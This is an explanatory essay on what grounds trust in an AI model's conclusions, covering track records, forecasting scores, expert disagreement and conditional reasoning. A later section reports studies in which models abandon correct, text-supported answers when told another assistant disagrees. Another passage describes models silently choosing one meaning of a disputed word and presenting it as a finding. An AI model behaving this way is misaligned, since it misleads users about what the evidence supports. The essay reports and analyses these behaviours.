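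Philosophers dispute whether high stakes change what people know or only what they should do, but the practical consequence is much the same. If acting on a right answer gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and p is the chance that the answer is right, then acting is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If p is 95%, this holds as long as the loss is less than 19 times the gain. If p is 70%, the loss has to be less than about 2.3 times the gain. If the woman in the pension example is deciding whether to retire early, and a mistake would lose her five times what a right answer would gain her, she could act on the 95% figure for all applicants but not on the 70% figure for people like her.

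Like most users, she can't measure either figure herself. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test systems together with the people who use them, in some cases with something like clinical trials. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, and the problems the developers foresee. So some transparency is still necessary, but more for the certifier than for the user.

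The dispute has practical consequences in medicine. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), by Durán and Karin Jongsma, argues that reliability gives doctors reasons to trust a system's results without transparency. A reply, *Response*, objects that Durán and Jongsma confuse distinct technical concepts and ignore methods that engineers already use where safety is critical. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) supports trust based on reliability. It recommends studying how accurately a model predicts and how it affects medical decisions, and warns that doctors may wrongly dismiss a model when its explanation conflicts with what they know.

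### Trusting what nobody can explain

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. People only rely on a lamp, so they are annoyed if it fails, but they may well feel betrayed if a friend they trust gives away a secret.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, uses differences of this kind to argue that AI does not have to be explainable for people to trust it in the ways that matter. Trusting someone's goodwill plausibly requires some explanation, because people need to understand why that person acts as they do. But he thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way, because they lack the kind of mind that goodwill requires. It can be appropriate to use them without constantly questioning them, and good evidence that they work is enough for that.

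In an interview on Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron imagines that someone finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and its owner learns over time that they are always good. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but it seems perfectly reasonable to keep using it. He adds that an explanation would make a device easier to rely on but isn't strictly required.

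Ning Fan replied in 2025 that such systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, answered that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks, given a sound inductive basis. Much therefore depends on what counts as a sound basis. One looks easy to get for the recipe device, because its owner finds out the same evening whether a recommendation was good, a bad dinner does little harm, and tastes change slowly. But if a system predicts which patients will develop a disease in ten years, nobody can check the predictions until much later, and by then the developers may have replaced the system several times.

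Pritchard raises a different objection in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He argues that generative AI is an "unsafe" source of information and so cannot give people knowledge. In epistemology, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain of losing, but many philosophers deny that this person knows it before the draw, because the ticket could easily win. If Pritchard is right, a good record may not give people knowledge. It can still make it rational to act on an answer, just as the odds make it rational for the ticket holder not to spend the prize in advance.

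### What a record leaves out

Baron himself gives an example in which a record of accuracy would not be enough. If Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, told people they owed money and gave no reason except that an AI had worked it out, they would have no way to challenge the decision. Even if the AI were right in 95% of cases, that would not help people in the other 5% show that it was wrong about them.

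Reasons can show where an error lies. Durán describes how NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing painkillers, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A patient like her can't dispute anything specific in a risk score alone, but if she also had a list of the prescriptions behind it, she could point to the ones for her pets.

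A model's reasoning can also show that a case is unusual in a way nobody had thought to record. In a well-known experiment, a program for telling huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background of the photos. A husky owner who learns this knows not to rely on the program's general record for a photo taken in winter.

Finally, reasons can show what would change the conclusion. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where it had worked on every flight. The software converted a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the number was too big. Ariane 4's successful flights hadn't revealed this limit. The conversion was safe on Ariane 4 because the number always stayed small enough, and anyone who knew that would have known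 what to check before putting the software on a faster rocket.

Only some of these uses require a faithful explanation. Kathryn could check the prescriptions on the list even if the score also depended on something else. But if the program had relied on the shape of the ears, an explanation that mentioned the snow would mislead the husky's owner. A stated principle, such as the one GPT-5.2 gave for not swerving the car, would also be misleading if the model had based its answer on something else.

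People who have both a record and an explanation can combine them with Bayes' rule. The woman with the two-country pension starts at 70%, the figure for her class. If she checks the explanation as well as the careful reader in the earlier example, whose acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and it passes, her confidence should rise to 92%. If she had started from 95%, the figure for all applicants, she would have reached 99% and underestimated her risk of a wrong pension by a factor of about eight.

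## What supports a conclusion about an unpredictable matter?

A pension has a correct amount on the day a model calculates it, while the price of copper in 2030 is not yet determined. A model can explain why it expects the price to rise, and every fact in the explanation may be true, but nobody can check the conclusion until 2030. Until then, people can only ask whether any person or machine has been able to answer questions of this kind.

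### Regular cues and practice with feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when experience produces real skill. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. He began with his own intuition. When he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he knew how each would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

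Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. There must be regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses in one study could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers later identified the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A stock trader has much less to learn from. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and the price would be higher.

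Cues can be regular without making the outcome certain. Poker meets both conditions, because good players learn to recognise favourable bets even though they lose many of them. Long-range politics seems to lack regular cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex.

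People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and felt the patient's tongue to confirm it. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail could similarly cause the withdrawals that ruin it.

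Models need regular cues as much as people do. If nothing observable today indicates whether copper will be expensive or cheap, reading more will not help a model predict its price. But a model may find cues that people have missed. The failure of Tetlock's experts is evidence that regular cues are scarce, but it does not prove that there are none. The argument about shares is harder to rebut, because traders would soon use any widely available model that could predict prices, and the prices would adjust.

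The need for practice is harder to apply to a language model. A nurse makes a judgment and learns within days whether it was right. A language model first learns from text, which may cover more elections than anyone could live through. But much of that text explains events after their outcome was known, and learning to continue it teaches a model to write like an analyst, whether or not the analyst predicted well. Developers can add the missing practice by having a model forecast events and rewarding it according to what happened. Users rarely know how much of this practice a model has had, or on which subjects.

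Skill is also usually uneven. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is typical of professionals, so a good record of predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting wars. Even within one subject, the cases can change over time until they differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. The small model in the iGSM study, for example, became far less accurate when the problems merely got longer.

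Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on a forecaster's confidence to judge a conclusion. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. It is safer to ask how predictable the environment is and what chance the forecaster has had to learn it.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is not simply right or wrong when the event happens. Forecasting contests therefore use scores such as the Brier score:

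Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The last column below gives the average score over many events that each have a 70% chance of happening.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
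| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest 70% does best on average. Someone who says 90% does no better than someone who shrugs and says 50%, because the occasional 0.81 uses up all the gains. If f is the forecast and p the true chance, the average score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can reduce the first part to zero by stating the true chance. The second part, 0.21 here, comes from the event itself. It shrinks only if the forecaster finds cues that separate cases where the event will happen from cases where it won't.

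A single result can mislead. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, then 70% of the time someone who said 90% will get a better score than someone who said 70%.

### Do better explanations come with better forecasts?

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, though with explanations written by people. The data came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, reasoning that time was running out and that Kim Jong-un had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

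The researchers used each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question, provided it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every explanation on 60 features, such as statistical reasoning, attention to timing, extreme confidence and oversimplification. The researchers call these features explanation quality markers. Each received 0 for no evidence, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. The researchers combined the scores into one number, using a statistical procedure to find the weights that best predicted accuracy, and tested those weights on forecasts that had not been used to find them.

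To adjust for question difficulty, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the crowd forecast, the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts. If the crowd forecast was 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the forecaster gained 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

Better explanations tended to accompany better forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, the forecast with the better explanation would be the more accurate of two in roughly 56% of cases. The correlation is low partly because of luck, since a sensible forecast of 10% still looks bad when the event happens. When the researchers averaged over a season for the 1,770 entries with at least ten qualifying forecasts, the correlation rose to 0.51. Under the same assumption, the person with the better explanations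 would be the more accurate of two in roughly 67% of cases.

A track record did better still as a guide to the person. In a further test, Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next:

| Known about the forecast or forecaster | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
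| Length of explanations | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The explanation was slightly more useful than past accuracy for judging a single forecast, perhaps because it concerns that specific forecast. It is also available before any track record exists.

The quality of an explanation was more useful for identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. When all forecasts were sorted into nine equal groups by explanation quality, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy hardly improved in the groups above that. A very poor explanation is therefore evidence against a forecast, but readers gain little by preferring a brilliant explanation to a decent one.

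Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%. Most people explained why the event would or would not happen, and few asked how often similar events had happened before. Extreme confidence, reliance on gut feeling and looking only for confirming evidence were all associated with worse forecasts.

Human readers noticed many of the same qualities but weighted them badly. Other forecasters in the tournament had rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the markers. The raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length did not predict accuracy, and they hardly penalised extreme confidence.

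That comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. They saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability and could judge whether the two matched, which was one of the most useful markers. The formula that combined the markers was also based on which ones had predicted accuracy in earlier results. In a second dataset of 42,809 forecasts, with different questions and a different rating scale, human ratings did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). The events in that dataset happened in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have used knowledge of the outcomes to recognise good forecasts.

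These results may not carry over to explanations that models write. A person who hasn't thought about base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, usually won't mention any. A model can produce a base rate, two caveats and a measured tone for almost any probability, which would weaken the link. This should be possible to test, because Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents political forecasts by three AI companies with their reasoning and records how the questions turn out.

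### How long a record takes

Suppose a model has picked the right side of yes-or-no questions 70% of the time. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the number n of independent questions:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

A model's true success rate usually lies within two standard errors of the observed one. If the model has been right 70% of the time, two standard errors equal ten percentage points when the number of resolved forecasts is 4 × 0.21 / 0.01 = 84. After 84 forecasts, we can therefore say only that the model is probably right between 60% and 80% of the time. Narrowing this to five points either way takes 336 forecasts. Telling a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes about 640 questions each, if they answer different ones.

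Independent forecasts are hard to obtain. Forecasts about 84 seats in the same election may all fail if the polls are wrong. If the 84 forecasts fall into 21 groups of four that succeed or fail together, the uncertainty doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Testing a model on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but less reliable, because the model may have read about the outcomes.

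Forecasting contests can produce a live record within months because their many questions resolve soon. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, holds a Cup each season for people and machines. In September 2025, NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reported that an AI from the British company Mantic had come eighth. A year later, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

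One win is limited evidence of forecasting skill. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that luck plays a large part in any such contest. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky. The steady rise over several Cups, including a third place in spring 2026, is stronger evidence than the win.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost every time if the teams were equally good. The teams may still differ, since a range calculated from the p-value allows a true lead of up to about six points for either side. Even a six-point lead for the professionals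 would be much smaller than their 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025.

The choice of bot also matters, because an arbitrary AI system may not forecast as well as the best ten bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

A good score may also come from somewhere other than the model's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records, using a separate set of forecasting questions called ForecastBench. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price, which works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters had done worse on these questions than the market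 price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had demonstrably beaten it. A system that copied the price and wrote a thoughtful essay about it would have earned an excellent record. People could reasonably rely on its probabilities, but the essays would add nothing to the information in the market price.

So outcomes can establish that an AI system is reliable for events a few weeks or months away, whether or not its explanations are sound. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from them. The objection is correct, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making it.

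### Predictions that resolve late or never

A ten-year forecast gives no feedback for ten years, and by then the model that made it will be long out of use. Its successors' records on short-term questions are some evidence of general competence, but not of how quickly that competence declines as the forecast period lengthens. Tetlock's results with newspaper readers are a reason to expect a large decline.

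Even short-term forecasting skill may not extend to conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, researchers had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Policy advice usually takes this form, and it is hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

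A conditional forecast may also fail to show whether the condition causes the outcome. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, crashes will be more common after Democratic victories even if the party does nothing to cause them. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI systems can tell causes from such correlations. In the game, unlike in a real country, they can return to an earlier point, change one thing and see what happens.

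AI progress has been hard to forecast. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematical questions) that year. That November, as Torres reported, a mathematician used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such surprise could be bad luck, because events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest a fault in the method. Some experts disagree that there is a problem.

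For long-range questions, the base rate is usually the best place to start. Suppose a model predicts that a city's new tram line will open on schedule in 2036 and gives good reasons. If 12 of 40 comparable lines opened on schedule, the starting estimate is 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 44%. The model's reasons can then shift the estimate. Suppose one reason is that the city has already hired a contractor, which was true at this stage of 60% of the on-time lines and 40% of the late ones. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the estimate from 30% to 39%. An estimate of 90% would require much stronger evidence.

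Detail can make a prediction more convincing while adding conditions that must hold for it to come true. If a project has five stages and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

When the answer is a quantity, a range shows the uncertainty that a single figure omits. Suppose the price of copper typically moves by $1,000 a tonne in a year, and each year's change is independent of the last. The changes partly cancel out, so the typical forecast error grows with the square root of time, reaching $3,000 after nine years. If a model gives the same narrow range for next year and for nine years ahead, the range probably doesn't account for this growth. The $3,000 figure also depends on the market continuing to work as it does now, and a new technology that replaces copper could make the error much larger.

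Ranges can be scored as well. In the second dataset that Karvetski and colleagues used, forecasters gave three values, which they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the 75% value, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit by which the outcome lands above it and 0.25 for each unit by which it lands below. If a forecaster sets this value at $12,000 for the price of copper and the price ends up at $14,000, the penalty is 1,500. At $10,000, the penalty is 500. Over many forecasts, someone who keeps the range too narrow in order to look well informed will get a higher total penalty.

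A long-range prediction is easier to check if it comes with conditions for revising it. If a model predicts that battery prices will halve in ten years, a steady decline would be about 6.7% a year, or 19% after three years. The prediction could include the condition that a fall of less than 10% by then should lower the model's confidence. If prices fall by only 5%, they will have to drop by 8.8% a year for the remaining seven years to meet the prediction. The condition has to be set in advance because a fluent model can later explain almost any figure as a temporary delay. Passing the three-year test would still provide little evidence about obstacles that appear only in year eight.

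Sometimes the right response is to withhold judgment. If there are no comparable cases, no early signs to watch for and no track record on similar questions, a precise probability has little support, however careful the reasoning looks. People may still have to decide, but they can sometimes do so without one.

Suppose a café owner could move next to the planned tram stop. Taking the contractor into account, the chance that the line opens on schedule is between 22% and 54%. If she would gain €90,000 from a punctual opening and lose €10,000 from a late one, moving is worthwhile on average at any probability above 10%, so she can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If she would gain only €20,000, the threshold rises to 33%, and the evidence does not show whether the probability is above or below it. In that case, she would do better to look for a short lease or wait until the city starts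 laying track.

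## What supports a conclusion on which experts disagree?

The café owner will find out in 2036 whether her tram line opened on schedule, but waiting won't settle some disputes. Suppose a town is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on its main road from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. Traffic engineers disagree among themselves, as do residents, and a model can write a coherent case for either side. How much such a case can establish depends on what people disagree about.

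### Evidence, words and values

The engineers may disagree because the evidence is incomplete. One expects the lower speed limit to prevent four serious injuries a year, based on results from city centres. Another thinks those results don't apply to a wide through road, and expects the limit to prevent one. There is a correct number, but the town may never learn it exactly because it can't count the injuries that would have happened without the change.

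Experts may also disagree because they mean different things by a word. Suppose slower traffic attracts cyclists to a road, so that bicycle trips rise from 100,000 to 200,000 a year while minor cycling injuries rise from 10 to 12. The road is now safer if "safer" means a lower risk per trip, which has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,000, but not if it means fewer people getting hurt. No count of injuries can show which meaning to use, though a law or the purpose of the question sometimes does.

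Finally, people who agree about the injuries and what the words mean may still disagree about how much delay to drivers is acceptable to prevent one injury. Philosophers dispute whether moral facts make one answer correct. Even if they do, nobody has a test for those facts that all sides accept.

Expert disputes can have any of these sources, and some come from mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written research proposals, then discuss their differences in pairs. Another model sorted the reasons for disagreement in the transcripts, so the shares are approximate. About 32% concerned evidence, such as how well a technique would generalise or whether earlier work existed. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A further 11% came from confusing text or doubt about how far a proposal had to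 answer the question behind it. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

Discussion can clear up a misreading within minutes, but it did not produce general agreement here. Two researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher was still strongly confident in after the discussion.

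### Choosing between experts

Most people cannot settle the engineers' dispute themselves and have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism came up earlier, examined this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
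- how many other experts agree with each side
- what independent judges of expertise think of the rivals, including the degrees and posts they hold
- signs of interests or biases
- the rivals' track records

Experts' arguments often rest on premises that only an expert can assess. If one engineer says that a rival's study failed to correct for regression to the mean, a resident may not know whether that is true or whether it matters. Towns tend to change a road after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The resident can still notice that one engineer answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts that this is some evidence of greater expertise, but quick and smooth replies may also come from practice at debating. With a language model the evidence is weaker, because the same model can answer objections smoothly on behalf of either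 engineer.

The number of experts on each side can also mislead. Suppose 20 engineers side with the first one, but all of them would have repeated whatever he said. They would be just as likely to agree if he were wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence that he is right. Goldman argues that extra experts count only to the extent that they would have noticed an error.

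Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot judge the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. After enough correct predictions, that person has good grounds to believe the astronomer about matters that nobody else can check.

C. Thi Nguyen's "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2018) describes fields in which only an expert can recognise an expert. Novices in these fields have no test of their own, such as checking whether a predicted eclipse occurs, and no connected field supplies one. Moral and artistic judgment are the most likely examples. Nguyen does not think that novices in these fields are helpless, but those with poor judgment tend to choose advisers who share their faults. The advisers then confirm those faults, which makes the next choice of adviser worse. Asking a model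 which moral adviser to trust does not avoid this problem, because the person still needs some way to tell whether the model's moral judgment is any good.

Philosophers disagree about how an expert should respond when an equally well-informed colleague reaches a different conclusion. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Conciliationists, including Christensen and Adam Elga, say that both should become much less confident, since neither has independent grounds for thinking that the other made the mistake. Defenders of steadfast views reply that a person who has reasoned correctly may sometimes hold firm. Thomas Kelly takes a position in between and says that the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact of the disagreement. Critics of conciliationism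 add that its supporters should, by their own standard, doubt it, because able philosophers reject it. A bystander who hasn't done the sum and knows only that two competent people got different answers gets little help from any of these positions.

### What models do when experts disagree

A model can also be told that someone disagrees with it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant "specialized in" the field had given the opposite answer. They gave no reason for the disagreement and had the model answer again.

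In medicine, accuracy across the five models fell from 87.3% to 79.3%. It fell from 86.0% to 82.8% in science and from 85.9% to 77.0% in law. All five models were likelier to change a wrong answer than a right one, but that is not enough to help. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, reconsidering raises accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers changed) / (share of right answers changed) > a / (1 − a)

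Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. A model that changes 10% of the right answers loses 90, so to break even it must correct 90 of the 100 wrong ones. It must therefore change wrong answers at nine times the rate it changes right ones. When experts disagreed, the five models' ratios of these two rates were between 1.1 and 5.8.

The word "specialized" was only part of the cause. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% and 23.3%, so an anonymous assistant's disagreement had almost the same effect as a specialist's. Newer models did better in a smaller test with different prompts. Across four of them, accuracy in medicine fell from 90.4% to 87.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost no accuracy, changing only seven of 249 answers across the three fields. But GPT-5.6-terra, from 2026,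 still lost 8.8 percentage points overall.

These questions had answers in the text, so the models were conceding points that were not really in dispute. A good adviser would hold firm on such points and hesitate only where the matter is open. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models hesitate over open questions. It uses 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent that answer the same legal question in opposite ways. Three people with legal training labelled every opinion on 14 points of legal philosophy, such as whether the judge follows the text of a law or its purpose. They could also choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two of them gave the same label 69% of the time.

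All the models tested chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three labels differed. This is encouraging, but part of the pattern comes from having only three options. Whenever all three labels differed, one annotator had also chosen "hard to say", perhaps because the opinion didn't address the point. The models were also judging which philosophy an opinion expresses, which is much easier to settle than which philosophy is right.

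TASTE tested models on a task where researchers' own judgment was the only standard. Its final set contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released later, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5's score rose to 69% on pairs where the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to.

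A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that both people and models had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers' schedule did allow only ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A more serious problem is that Baig and colleagues had no outcome to check the preferences against, so a model that picked better research than the researchers did would also have scored badly.

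### When a model picks the meaning

The models in Zheng and colleagues' study could answer "hard to say" because the form offered that option. In ordinary use, a model often has to answer yes or no. In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depict "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reading each book. The Bible contains passages that a reader could judge either way under that rule. If the model answers only yes or no, the district can't tell from the answer that the case was borderline.

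*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about the meaning. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may mean the most productive, the best leader or the one who gets on best with the team. If the model picks one of these meanings and returns a name, its choice of values looks like a finding about the applicants. An explanation can make this worse if it accurately describes how productive the chosen applicant was but doesn't mention that productivity was only one way to read "qualified".

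Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful, and that people and institutions do so all the time. They argue that models differ in the scale at which they do this, their confident prose and the lack of any procedure for appeal. A court that interprets a disputed word has to publish its reasons under a judge's name. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often the harm occurs, but it suggests asking the model which meanings it considered and whether its answer would change under the others.

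### From a verdict to a conditional conclusion

A resident of the town can likewise ask a model what would follow from each set of premises, rather than whether to lower the speed limit. Suppose "safer" means fewer serious injuries a year, 10,000 vehicles use the road each day, and the lower limit would delay each by 20 seconds. The delays would total about 20,000 hours a year. If the limit prevents four serious injuries a year, that is 5,000 hours of delay for each injury prevented, and if it prevents one, it is 20,000.

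| Most delay a resident would accept to prevent one serious injury | If the limit prevents four a year | If it prevents one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | Keep 50 | Keep 50 |
| 10,000 hours | Lower to 30 | Keep 50 |
| 30,000 hours | Lower to 30 | Lower to 30 |

Each cell is a conditional conclusion. For example, if preventing a serious injury is worth 10,000 hours of delay, and a lower limit would prevent four such injuries a year, then the town should lower the limit. Anyone can check that step, including people who reject both premises.

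Either estimate leads residents in the top row of the table to one decision and residents in the bottom row to another. Both groups can therefore ignore the engineers' dispute, and more data on injuries will not resolve their disagreement with each other. Residents in the middle row have a reason to pay for a better study, because their decision depends on which estimate is right.

Writing out the premises can reveal one that nobody had stated. The calculation assumes that 20 seconds lost by each of thousands of drivers can together outweigh one person's broken spine. Some philosophers reject this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television transmitter and receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuers must not wait until the match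 ends, however many people are watching. A resident who reasons this way about the road might lower the limit in every row.

An explanation is valuable here because it shows people where they disagree, but it cannot determine what they should choose. A model could add ten pages of true sentences about the suffering that injuries cause, and the residents would still have to supply the number of hours in the left-hand column. Reading those pages might change somebody's mind, as a good novel might, but that would not make the new number correct and the old one a mistake.

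Models seem well suited to listing the considerations. Earlier researchers had scored models' free-form answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by professional philosophers, and the results were disappointing. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write their own checklists instead. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' checklists contained, while the same models' free-form answers covered 68% to 72%. So a model's free-form answer may leave out considerations that the model could have listed.

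Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than critics believed. Their figures support this more firmly for finding considerations than for weighing them. Mistral 7B, an old seven-billion-parameter model, covered 86% of the considerations, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure barely separates weak models from strong ones. An AI judge also decided what counted as covered. Still, for a conditional conclusion, the town mainly needs a model to find the considerations, because the residents can weigh them.

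It is less certain that models derive the right conclusion from somebody else's premises. Zheng and colleagues asked models how an unnamed judge would decide a case. With no information about the judge, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, perhaps because they had memorized the case. The researchers then gave them a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, which a model had compiled from the judge's earlier opinions. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% on dissenting judges but fell from 91% to 83% on judges in the majority. Overall accuracy rose from 50%, which the design guaranteed, to 62%.

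The profiles clearly helped, though they only roughly summarise how a judge thinks, and some models may have recognised the judge from them. Even with the profile, the models usually gave the wrong answer for dissenters. So a conclusion that a model presents as following from a user's values may still be the majority's conclusion. A resident can catch this in the speed-limit table with a calculator, but a judge's philosophy involves no calculation to repeat, so the step from premises to conclusion needs its own argument.

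### Three safeguards

People who cannot check a disputed conclusion directly sometimes test how stable a model's answer is, for example by rewording the question or reordering the options. If the answer changes, it depended on something that should not matter. Reversing the order of two proposals in TASTE moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

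A stable answer shows much less. A model that always interprets "safer" as fewer injuries a year will give the same recommendation under any wording that keeps that word. Some rewordings also change the question. "Should the town slow its traffic?" and "Should the town protect its cyclists?" raise different considerations, so a thoughtful person might answer them differently. Pressuring the model is a poor substitute for rewording the question. In the 34 cases where GPT-5.6-terra abandoned an answer because a specialist disagreed, its first answer had been right 28 times (82%), only slightly below its usual 89%.

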